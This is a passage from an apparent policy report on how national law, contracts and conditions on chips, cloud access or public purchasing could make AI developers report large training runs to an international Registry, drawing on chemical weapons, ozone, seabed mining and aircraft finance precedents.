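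The rules for changing declared plans are the closest precedent for the Registry. A plant that decides to add an activity after its September filing must declare it at least 15 days before starting. It must also file again if it raises planned output by 20% or moves a start or end date by more than three months. Chemical companies have long told their government about commercial activity before it begins, as the reporting duty requires of AI developers.

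The penalties are modest. The eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets fines of up to $9,624 for wilfully failing to report and up to $48,119 a day for blocking an inspection. A knowing violation can also bring a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order the missing report. The inspection fine was originally $25,000, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998).

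The system has worked despite small fines. Steve Goldman, a Commerce Department official, said in 2002 that his office processed more than 700 declarations a year. By February 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections. But a chemical company with a lawful business loses little by filling in forms. An AI developer has more reason to risk a small fine, because reporting might reveal its timetable to rivals.

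### The American delay

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The United States signs the convention |
| 25 April 1997 | It ratifies |
| 29 April 1997 | The convention enters into force |
| 29 May 1997 | The first American declaration is due |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress's Implementation Act becomes law |
| 25 June 1999 | President Bill Clinton orders agencies to write the rules |
| 21 July 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes a draft |
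| 30 December 1999 | The industry rules take effect |
| 30 March 2000 | Companies' first declarations are due |
| 8 May 2000 | The Commerce Department announces that the OPCW has the first industry data |

Congress took about half of the three years between entry into force and the first data. The Senate had passed a version of the law about a year before the final one, which was near the back of a spending law of more than 900 pages, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies took another 14 months to issue rules. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, attributes the agencies' delay to a bureaucratic logjam, not to resistance from industry. Chemical companies had helped negotiate the convention and lobbied for it in the Senate.

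No American plant broke any rule during those years. Companies could not begin filling in declarations until the rules were final. Only the United States was in breach, and the same would be true under the state clause.

The gap led to more inspections in other countries. European governments complained that their plants had received close to 60% of all industry inspections in 1998, Levy reports. The OPCW had scheduled American inspections for 1999 and moved some of them to other countries when it became clear that they would not happen, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. This caused resentment, and inspectors still had too little to do, because members did not want second visits to their own plants before first visits to American ones. In June 1999 the OPCW's Director-General expected only "a token rate" of industry inspections for the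 rest of the year, although his staff could have managed two or three a week.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), the OPCW had inspected more than 300 industrial sites by May 2000. None were in the United States, although some belonged to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The first data the United States submitted covered 84 of the most sensitive sites, with data on an estimated 475 others still to come. Levy thought the worst damage was to American credibility, since the United States could hardly criticise other countries' compliance while it was breaking the treaty itself.

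The Act also created a breach of the convention that continued after the delay ended. It lets the President refuse an inspection requested by another party if he finds that it may threaten national security, although the convention obliges parties to accept such inspections. It also forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) warned that other countries might use these provisions as an excuse to do the same. A country can therefore pass an implementing law that still falls short of the treaty, and this is harder for the other Parties to notice than a missing law.

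### How the ozone law avoided the gap

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its parties to report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce, import and export. The United States ratified it in April 1988. That August the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules for American companies under the existing Clean Air Act, timed to take effect with the protocol on 1 January 1989.

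Congress gave the system a firmer basis in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, five months after the parties agreed to tighten the protocol. Section 603 requires each company that produces, imports or exports a listed substance to report the amounts to the EPA, normally every quarter, and a responsible officer must sign each report. Under Section 614, the stricter provision governs if the statute and the protocol conflict. By contrast, the exemptions Congress wrote into the chemical weapons law cut back what the treaty required.

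In December 2020, Congress passed a law to phase down the refrigerants known as HFCs. The United States was not yet bound by the protocol's later amendment on HFCs, which it ratified in October 2022. Legislating before ratification is easier where an agency has regulated an industry for decades. AI developers have no equivalent of the EPA, so a reporting law would have to create an office or give the work to an existing one.

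### A checklist for an AI reporting law

A drafter can check a national law against these questions:

1. Who must report?
2. What triggers the report, and when is it due?
3. Which office receives it?
4. May that office pass it to the Registry?
5. Can anybody inspect?
6. What does a failure cost?
7. Who changes the threshold?
8. Does the demand for information respect the constitution?

The duty should cover anyone able to do a large training run, including a university. Limits based on revenue are risky because a new laboratory can spend billions of investors' dollars before it sells anything. Government projects need a separate rule. The chemical regulations exclude Defense and Energy Department facilities but cover a government-owned site that a private company leases and uses as it likes. The same distinction would stop a developer from escaping the duty by renting a federal data centre.

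The law needs a rule for counting computation as well as a reporting threshold. Under the chemical rules, a plant that produces 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and consumes 300 kilograms has nothing to declare, because neither activity alone passes one metric ton. A similar gap in an AI law would let a developer train a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 FLOP and report neither, although together they exceed the 10^26 threshold. The law should count all the computation that goes into one model. It should also cover runs that grow past the threshold after they start, since developers can't report these 30 days before the start.

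One national office should receive the reports, and companies should file early enough for it to forward them on time. If companies and the government have the same deadline of 30 days before the run, any delay in the office puts the country in breach.

A law can require companies to report and still make it hard for officials to share the reports with the Registry, as section 705 of the Defense Production Act does. The chemical weapons law handles this much better. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to low concentrations of Schedules 2 and 3 chemicals* and the sections after it exempt companies' confidential information from public requests but direct the government to give it to the OPCW as the convention requires. An official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison.

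Without inspections, the government would know only what developers chose to declare, but inspections need money. The Arms Control Association reported that in early 2000 the Commerce Department said it lacked the budget and staff to host as many visits as the OPCW wanted, and that it did not intend to host more than one team at a time.

Penalties should grow with the cost of the training run, since a $9,624 fine would not influence a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. It also helps to drop the word "wilfully" from the civil fine, so that the regulator has to prove only that no report arrived, which is easier than proving the company's intent.

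Thresholds written into statutes tend to remain unchanged. In 1998, Congress exempted substances containing less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical from reporting. The convention's members agreed on a guideline of 30% in May 2000, but the U.S. Code still has the 80% threshold. Changes made by agency regulation also take time, and the United States did not implement some of the members' post-1999 decisions until it issued a rule in 2006. Such delays would be too long for AI. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable over time, so their draft treaty allows its thresholds to be changed after it takes effect.

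### What a government may make a company disclose

A developer's American lawyers would probably start with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government may require advertisers to include plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose. That rule doesn't cover opinions, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that California had probably gone too far when it made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

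Who reads the report also matters. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the appeals court in Washington rejected an investment firm's objection to giving information to the securities regulator in confidence, partly because the regulator was the only audience. A confidential report that gives a date, a place and an amount of computation therefore looks fairly safe from legal challenge, more so than a duty to publish an essay on the dangers of one's own model. The developer could still argue that a Registry with Chinese members is a different audience from an American agency, and no court has settled that point.

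Other parts of the Constitution affect the design more than the outcome:

- Under *Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand reports from a company if it has authority over the subject, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. Asking for "all information about advanced AI" would invite trouble.
- *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) generally requires a warrant for a workplace safety inspection if the owner refuses entry. The chemical weapons law provides for such warrants, and an AI law should too.
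- In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets and then discloses them. It owes nothing if the law told the company beforehand how the government might use the data.

The *Monsanto* rule is a good reason to name the Registry in the statute, because a developer that files knowing its report will go abroad cannot easily complain about the transfer. The company could not rely on the privilege against self-incrimination either, because American courts do not extend it to corporations.

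Drafters can avoid much of this litigation by requiring companies to report less. The chemical law allows the government to require only reports that it reasonably needs for the OPCW, and the convention limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs for its work. The Bureau of Export Administration still received several comments about confidentiality when it consulted companies on its draft. One company feared that lists of declared plants would let campaigners stigmatise lawful production, and the bureau promised to keep as few lists as possible. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would require reports of training code and data, so a law carrying it out would lead to a much harder fight over trade secrets.

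### A model provision

An American law for the worked example might read:

1. A developer based in the United States shall report any training run above 10^26 FLOP to the Secretary of Commerce at least 45 days before the run begins, wherever it takes place. "Developer" includes a university, and companies under common control count as one developer.
2. All computation used to train one model counts as one run. If a run that began below the threshold is going to pass it, the developer shall report at least 45 days before it does.
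3. The report shall give the developer's name, the location of the computing, the planned start date and the estimated FLOP.
4. The Secretary shall send the report to the Registry within 10 days and shall otherwise keep it confidential.
5. The Secretary may inspect records and computing facilities to check compliance, with the developer's consent or a warrant.
6. A developer that fails to report is liable to a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the run. A court may order it to report and to suspend the run until 30 days after the report.
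7. If the Registry changes its threshold, the Secretary shall propose the same change by regulation within 60 days and adopt it within 180 days. A threshold below 10^25 FLOP requires an act of Congress.
8. This law applies from the day the treaty enters into force for the United States, whether or not the Secretary has issued regulations.

Paragraph 8 is included because companies had no obligations under the chemical weapons law until the agencies finished their rules. Here the statute itself contains the duty, and regulations can fill in details such as how to estimate FLOP. The Bureau of Export Administration offered companies binding rulings on whether a particular chemical was covered, and the Secretary could offer similar rulings on unusual training runs.

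The lower limit in paragraph 7 is a compromise. It leaves any large extension of the duty to Congress, which should make the provision easier to defend in court. But if the Registry voted for 10^24 FLOP and the treaty made that vote binding, the United States would be in breach until Congress agreed. Paragraph 1 mentions universities to supply the clear wording that the Supreme Court found missing in *Bond*.

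### State laws and the bills in Congress

No American law yet requires what the model provision would. California and New York have AI safety laws, and members of Congress had put forward three serious federal proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty on developers | Main gap for the Registry |
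|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | No report before a training run |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No report before a training run |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Transparency and independent checks | No binding federal safety standards, and no stated link to an international body |
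| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Get approval before releasing a model | Approval comes after training |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Accept government testing before a model is used, even internally | Most measures start after 18 months |

SB 53 is closest to the Registry's duty in its definitions. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it, which deals with the splitting problem. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, but it does not have to tell anybody then. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They face fines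 of up to $1 million per violation.

New York follows the same pattern. Its law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states apply a revenue test only to the category of large developers, while a June 2026 federal draft would have excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The states' approach is better for a registry.

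California and New York could amend their laws to require training-run reports, but they could not send those reports to the Registry without legal risk. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but it does not mention international bodies. The US Constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, and *Garamendi* shows that courts may block state laws that interfere with the President's foreign policy. A state law could at most collect data for the federal government to forward, and only from developers within that state's jurisdiction.

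Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. Under the July bill, anyone training a model above 10^26 operations was a frontier developer, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, but only larger companies, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, had to register. In a statement from Obernolte's office, a supporter said that linking coverage to spending would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

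Such a register could help with the model treaty article's yearly list of developers with enough computing capacity for a reportable run, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. The full title of the House of Representatives bill, *The FRONTIER Act*, refers to AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests its sponsors meant to rely on Congress's power over commerce.

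Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is tougher but less suitable. It would require developers to get a government license before releasing advanced models, in effect writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. A developer could therefore complete a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP before applying, and would never have to apply if it kept the model for itself.

The SAFE AI Act fits best. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use, so unreleased models would be tested too. Hashim and colleagues also describe a power to enforce limits on companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input, and officials could not enforce a limit on it without learning about training runs. A short amendment could turn that power into a requirement to report training runs in advance and allow the government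 to share the reports.

Its timetable is a problem, though. Most measures would begin after 18 months, longer than the 14 months agencies took to write the chemical rules, and the draft still has to become a bill and pass. It has one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues do not mention a power to send company data to an international body in any of the three proposals, so each would probably need something like paragraph 4 of the model provision. It may be simplest to add the whole provision to whichever bill advances first, since the provision does not depend on the rest of the bill and requires much less of companies than licensing would.

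### Whether to ratify or legislate first

The safest order is to pass the law, prepare the regulations, and then ratify. The United States did this with the Genocide Convention. The Senate consented in February 1986 on condition that the President wait for an implementing law before ratifying. Congress passed one in the autumn of 1988, and the United States ratified that November.

This meant nearly three years outside the convention, and governments sometimes have good reasons not to wait. The Clinton administration wanted to join the Chemical Weapons Convention before it entered into force, so that Americans could help set up the OPCW. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, without an implementing law. The chance to attend the first meetings of the Registry, where members might decide how to count FLOP, would similarly tempt governments to ratify before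 passing a law.

Waiting also has a problem when several countries do it. Congress may not want to burden American developers until China has bound its own, and Beijing may reason in the same way. A trigger like the one in paragraph 8 avoids this, since each legislature can pass its law early and developers owe nothing until the treaty is in force. The treaty can add a matching condition:

"This treaty shall enter into force 60 days after the United States, China and the European Union have each notified the Registry that their implementing law is ready to take effect."

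For the EU, that law would be an amendment to the AI Act. The condition gives each of the three a veto over the start date, which is a drawback if one of them is stalling. But binding the United States to the treaty while its reporting law is still in committee would mostly lead to breaches.

Drafters should also ask for the text of each law, not only a notice that it exists. The American exemptions on inspections and samples were public in the Implementation Act eighteen months before the first OPCW inspectors reached an American plant. If the treaty gave the other Parties 60 days to object to an inadequate law, they could raise the problem before they were bound.

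Missing laws are the easiest failure to notice if somebody counts them. As of July 2021, more than 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, 74 parties had not told the OPCW that they had adopted laws covering all the basic measures, according to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*. Four had not even named a national authority. Many of these countries have little chemical industry, so the practical harm may be small. In AI, only a handful of developers matter, so a single missing law could leave one of them uncovered.

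Missing reports are the next sign. Levy found that in late 1999 the OPCW still lacked declarations from nearly a quarter of its members. Declarations then came in quickly, and every party had submitted its first by the members' meeting in May 2000, according to the Acronym Institute. Political pressure evidently can work when everyone knows which reports are missing. The OPCW knew which were missing because every party owed a declaration, even if it had no relevant industry. The Registry should likewise require every Party to file once a year, if only to state that nobody on its territory carried out a reportable run.

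A false report is much harder to detect. Researchers can estimate the computation used to train a released model. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but they caution that public data allow confident estimates for only some models. An estimate well above the threshold with no matching report would justify an inspection. For an unreleased model, the government would have to rely on electricity use, chip purchases or an employee willing to talk.

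## Binding companies by contract or conditions of access instead of legislation

A company can take on obligations to an international body by agreeing to them. Seabed mining companies do so by contract, and others accept conditions to protect a loan or to buy equipment. These arrangements don't need a statute ordering companies to report, but they all depend on some national law. They also work only if the company wants something it would lose by refusing.

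### Contracts for exploring the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no country owns the minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation made up of the convention's parties, controls access to them. A company that wants to explore there signs a contract with the Authority, normally for 15 years, and gets the exclusive right to look for a particular kind of mineral in a defined area.

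In return, the company must report on its work every year, collect environmental data and admit inspectors. When it applies, it must also agree to accept the convention's rules and the Authority's decisions as enforceable. A company clause is meant to achieve the same result without the company's signature.

The Authority can impose fines in proportion to a violation. It can suspend or end a contract only if the company ignores a final ruling, or commits serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings. Except in emergencies, the company must first have a reasonable opportunity to go to court. Unusually, the company can go to an international court, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), which hears disputes between companies and the Authority.

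### Why the company also needs a sponsor

A private company must have a sponsoring state, usually its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. In 2010 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, worried that it could not afford to pay for damage caused by a company it sponsored. At its suggestion, the Authority asked the Chamber what sponsoring states are responsible for. The judges answered in an advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

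The judges explained that sponsors are necessary because the convention "binds only States Parties", while mining companies are subject to national law. The sponsor has to use its own legal system to make the convention's rules effective for the company. The judges took this view even though the convention refers to a contractor's "obligations under this Convention", so a treaty clause that addresses companies may not be enough on its own to bind them.

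A sponsor must "ensure" that its company complies. The judges read this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, which includes passing suitable laws and enforcing them. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and measures that were once adequate may become inadequate as technology changes. A sponsor that meets the standard does not have to pay for damage its company causes. If the company can't pay, the loss goes uncompensated, so the judges suggested a trust fund.

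This reading weakens the third paragraph of the model treaty article, under which each Party "shall ensure" that developers report. A Party that enforced a good reporting law would probably not be in breach just because one developer hid a run. Drafters who want governments to answer for every missing report should add: "A Party is responsible for any failure by a developer based in its territory to comply with paragraph 1."

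The judges also found that a sponsor cannot meet its obligations just by signing its own contract with the company, because outsiders could not rely on that contract against the sponsor and might never see it. The Chamber's rulings are enforceable in each party's territory in the same way as those of that party's highest court, but ITLOS noted that some countries may need legislation to make them so. Even a company that has signed a contract with an international body should therefore operate under a national law written for the purpose.

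### The Metals Company's application in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. The United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority and licenses its own companies under a 1980 statute, according to Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*. After the order, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for American approval through a US subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries already had contracts with the Authority: Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors.

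A contract binds the company that signs it, and the applicant in the United States was a different company from the two contractors. The Authority's Council nevertheless ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. NORI's contract was due for renewal in July 2026. NORI sued the Authority on 5 June, alleging a breach of due process and asking the Chamber to stop the Authority from cancelling the contract, according to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* notes that this case and a parallel one by Tonga Offshore Mining against the Authority were the first contentious cases in the Chamber's history.

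On 18 July, the judges gave NORI part of what it wanted. They unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and its decision on the extension (order quoted in ITLOS, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026), but they did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). The Authority replied that the orders did not prejudge the merits (International Seabed Authority, *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber*). It then extended NORI's contract that month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

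The American application has also advanced. On 28 April 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, found that the company's combined application for an exploration licence and a mining permit fully complied with NOAA's requirements (Ocean Mining Intel, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery*). In September conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application, saying the agency had kept the relevant studies from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

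So far, the group has pursued American approval without losing NORI's contract, but it could still lose it if the inquiry finds a violation. The convention also bars its parties from recognising rights to minerals acquired outside its rules, so metal mined under an American permit might be hard to sell in many countries. But the Authority's strongest penalty is to take back the right to explore, and that right is worth less to a company if a powerful state outside the system offers a substitute.

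### A contract between a developer and the Registry

The Registry could offer developers a contract before any legislature had acted. Its main terms might read:

1. The Developer shall report to the Registry any training run above 10^26 FLOP, by itself or by any company under common control with it, at least 30 days before the run begins.
2. For each failure to report, the Developer shall pay the Registry 5% of the cost of the run.
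3. Arbitrators sitting in London shall settle disputes under English law.
4. The Developer may end this contract on 24 months' notice.

The first term covers the gap that The Metals Company found. If a sister company of the California developer secretly trained a model, the developer would owe the money even though the sister company had signed nothing.

The third term lets the Registry use existing national law. The United States, France and China are parties to the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. The United States and China apply it only to commercial disputes, so a dispute over a bare promise to inform an international body might not qualify. It would be more likely to qualify if the Registry supplied a service in return, such as secure storage of technical records. This exchange would also help under English and American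 law, where a promise given for nothing is usually not a contract.

English law suits the second term because English courts ask whether an agreed payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and the Registry has a good argument that advance warning is such an interest. American courts tend to refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above any likely loss, and a missing report causes the Registry little measurable loss.

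If the Paris developer signed the contract and then hid a training run that cost €400 million, the Registry could seek an award of €20 million and ask a French court to enforce it. If the developer refused to sign, it would owe nothing. A mining company signs because it wants the minerals, but the Registry has nothing as valuable to offer AI developers.

### What an aircraft lender loses by not filing

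The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol set up a registry in Dublin where lenders and leasing companies record their rights in aircraft and engines online. No rule requires them to register, but under Article 29 a registered right ranks ahead of any unregistered one, even if its holder knew about the unregistered one.

Suppose one bank lends an airline $50 million against an airliner and doesn't file. A second bank lends $30 million against the same aircraft and files. The airline defaults, and the aircraft sells for $40 million. The second bank recovers its $30 million, and the first gets the remaining $10 million. If the first bank had filed before the second, it would have received the whole $40 million.

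National courts still decide who gets the money, so the priority rule must be part of their law. The United Kingdom put it into regulations, and the US Congress passed a short implementing law in 2004. But no inspector has to look for missing filings, because a lender that fails to file bears the loss.

An AI developer that failed to report would lose nothing comparable. A bank files to warn other lenders about its own claim, whereas a developer's report mainly benefits other people and may help its competitors. Drafters would have to create a loss, and there are precedents. In the United States, a copyright owner normally cannot sue for infringement of an American work until the Copyright Office has decided on an application to register it. Under the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, members' courts cannot enforce certain currency contracts that break another member's exchange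 controls.

A similar clause for the Registry might read: "No court of a Party shall award a developer damages for the theft or copying of a model unless the developer reported the training run before it began." If a former employee of the California developer took a model to a rival and the developer sued, the rival's lawyers would check the Registry and, if they found no report, ask the court to reject the claim for damages. A late report should not restore the claim, since developers would then wait to report until they needed to sue.

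This clause is more likely than a fine to work without an implementing law because it applies in disputes between private parties. In the United States, however, it would still need such a law if the Senate declared that the treaty was not self-executing.

The clause would help thieves. Limiting it to damages reduces this problem, because a court could still order the rival to stop using the model. The clause might also conflict with intellectual property treaties, which restrict the formalities a country may impose on foreign copyright owners and require protection for trade secrets. It also wouldn't worry a developer that is confident nobody could steal its model.

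### Conditions on chips, computing and sales

In international sport, leading athletes must tell anti-doping officials in advance where they will be. An athlete who misses three tests or filings within 12 months normally faces a two-year ban. Athletes accept these rules almost entirely because sports federations decide who may compete. Nobody has that kind of control over AI training, but suppliers, customers and governments each control something that many developers need.

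| Condition | Loss for a developer that refuses | National law behind it | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An export licence for chips requires the buyer to report | Further chips | Export control law | A developer that buys chips made in its own country |
| A cloud company asks for a Registry receipt | Computing time | Contract law | A developer with its own data centres |
| A government buys only from developers that report | Public contracts | Procurement law | A developer with no government customers |
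| A regulator asks for proof of a report before a model goes on sale | Access to that market | Usually a new statute | A developer that keeps the model for its own use |

Export controls carry the heaviest existing penalty. In October 2024 the US Commerce Department created an authorisation that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, in return for reporting and on-site reviews. A similar condition could require the Paris developer to report its training runs to the Registry. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a breach involving a $500 million order could in theory lead to a fine of up to $1 billion.

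The condition would not apply to the California developer, which needs no export licence to buy American chips at home. It would also have less influence over the Hangzhou developer if that company could train on Chinese chips. The United States could waive the condition whenever it wanted to sell more chips, and the Registry would have no right to object unless a treaty gave it one.

Cloud companies can act without a government. Each could require in its terms that customers show a Registry receipt before using enough computing power for a reportable run, and could suspend those that refuse. If the largest cloud companies agreed to do this, American and European competition authorities might treat the agreement as an unlawful boycott, so the companies would be safer deciding separately.

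Public contracts are a promising route in the United States because a 1949 law lets the President set policies for federal purchasing. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed President Carter to make large contractors follow wage guidelines. But several appeals courts later blocked President Biden's order that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, partly because they thought the order had too little to do with efficient purchasing. A condition that covers only developers selling AI to the government, and concerns the models they sell to it, would be more closely tied to efficient purchasing.

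The California developer could refuse and give up its federal sales. If it accepted and then falsely certified that it had reported, it could face a claim under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government would have to prove that the reports mattered to its decision to pay, so the contract should make payment depend on them.

A condition on market access usually requires a statute, but a statute in one large market might be enough. If the EU amended its AI Act to require proof of a Registry report, the California and Hangzhou developers would have to report before selling in Europe, whatever Congress or Beijing did. Trade rules would generally require the EU to treat European and foreign developers alike.

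### When a broken pledge has legal consequences

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but not to report training runs to an international body. A company that breaks such a pledge normally faces only criticism, because the pledge is a public statement rather than a contract. It can face legal consequences if it uses the pledge to attract customers or investors.

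Suppose each developer in the worked example states on its website, "We report every training run above 10^26 FLOP to the Registry at least 30 days in advance," and then hides a run.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. It would have to show that the California developer's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers on a point that mattered to them. Safety reporting might matter to a hospital choosing an AI supplier, but probably not to somebody asking a chatbot for recipes. A first violation usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Breaking that order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order on privacy.

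EU law addresses such pledges more directly. Under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that breaks a code of conduct it says it follows may be found to have misled consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect the average consumer's decision to buy. "We report every training run" would meet the first condition far more easily than "we are committed to transparency". National authorities enforce the directive through national law, so a French regulator could act against the Paris developer without a treaty. China also prohibits false advertising, but its authorities would decide whether to pursue the Hangzhou developer.

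Investors have a different claim under American securities law, which prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in unlisted companies. If the California developer repeated its sentence in a document for investors after hiding a run, shareholders could sue if they bought at an inflated price and lost money when the truth came out. They would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, so a developer that never mentioned the Registry would be safer than one that made false claims about it.

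That gives a company's lawyers a reason to make pledges vague or advise against them. Lawsuits by the people who can sue also don't meet a registry's needs. A regulator may obtain an order about advertising, and shareholders may recover money, but neither result gives the Registry its report 30 days before the run.

### What Microsoft has signed in Europe

A pledge becomes much stronger once a company repeats it in a contract. Microsoft promised to keep its cloud services running in Europe, and its *One year on* reports that the company has made this commitment "legally binding in contracts" with European governments and the European Commission. The contracts require Microsoft to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations. If it failed to do so, these customers could sue for breach of contract without having to prove that an advertisement had misled anyone.

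Governments could use the same method for the Registry. When France next buys AI services from the Paris developer, it could include a contract term that requires the developer to report training runs and lets the Registry enforce that duty. French, English and American law all allow a contract to give a third party such a right.

In October 2026 Microsoft also signed an agreement in Strasbourg with the Council of Europe, an international organisation (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the agreement as "establishing a framework for cooperation" to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement is not a treaty, because Microsoft is a company, and it does not make Microsoft a party to the Council's AI convention.

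The agreement with Microsoft could still be a contract if both sides meant to create legal obligations. The public description suggests they did not, since a judge could enforce little in a promise to cooperate for broad purposes. Some terms, such as confidentiality, may be binding even if the rest of the agreement only states intentions. But the description mentions no obligation for Microsoft to report a training run, and no consequence for refusing.

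The Council of Europe uses different language in its purchasing contracts. Its *Act of Engagement*, a form for hiring consultants to study AI in policing and justice, becomes "contractually binding" only when the organisation's representative signs it. The form is also part of a framework contract, so the word "framework" does not determine whether an agreement is binding.

The Registry could use a cooperation agreement only if Microsoft accepted a duty as specific as the first term of the model contract, a payment for breach, and a tribunal that could order that payment. International organisations are usually immune from suit in national courts, so Microsoft would probably also ask for arbitration to let it bring a claim if the Registry leaked Microsoft's plans.
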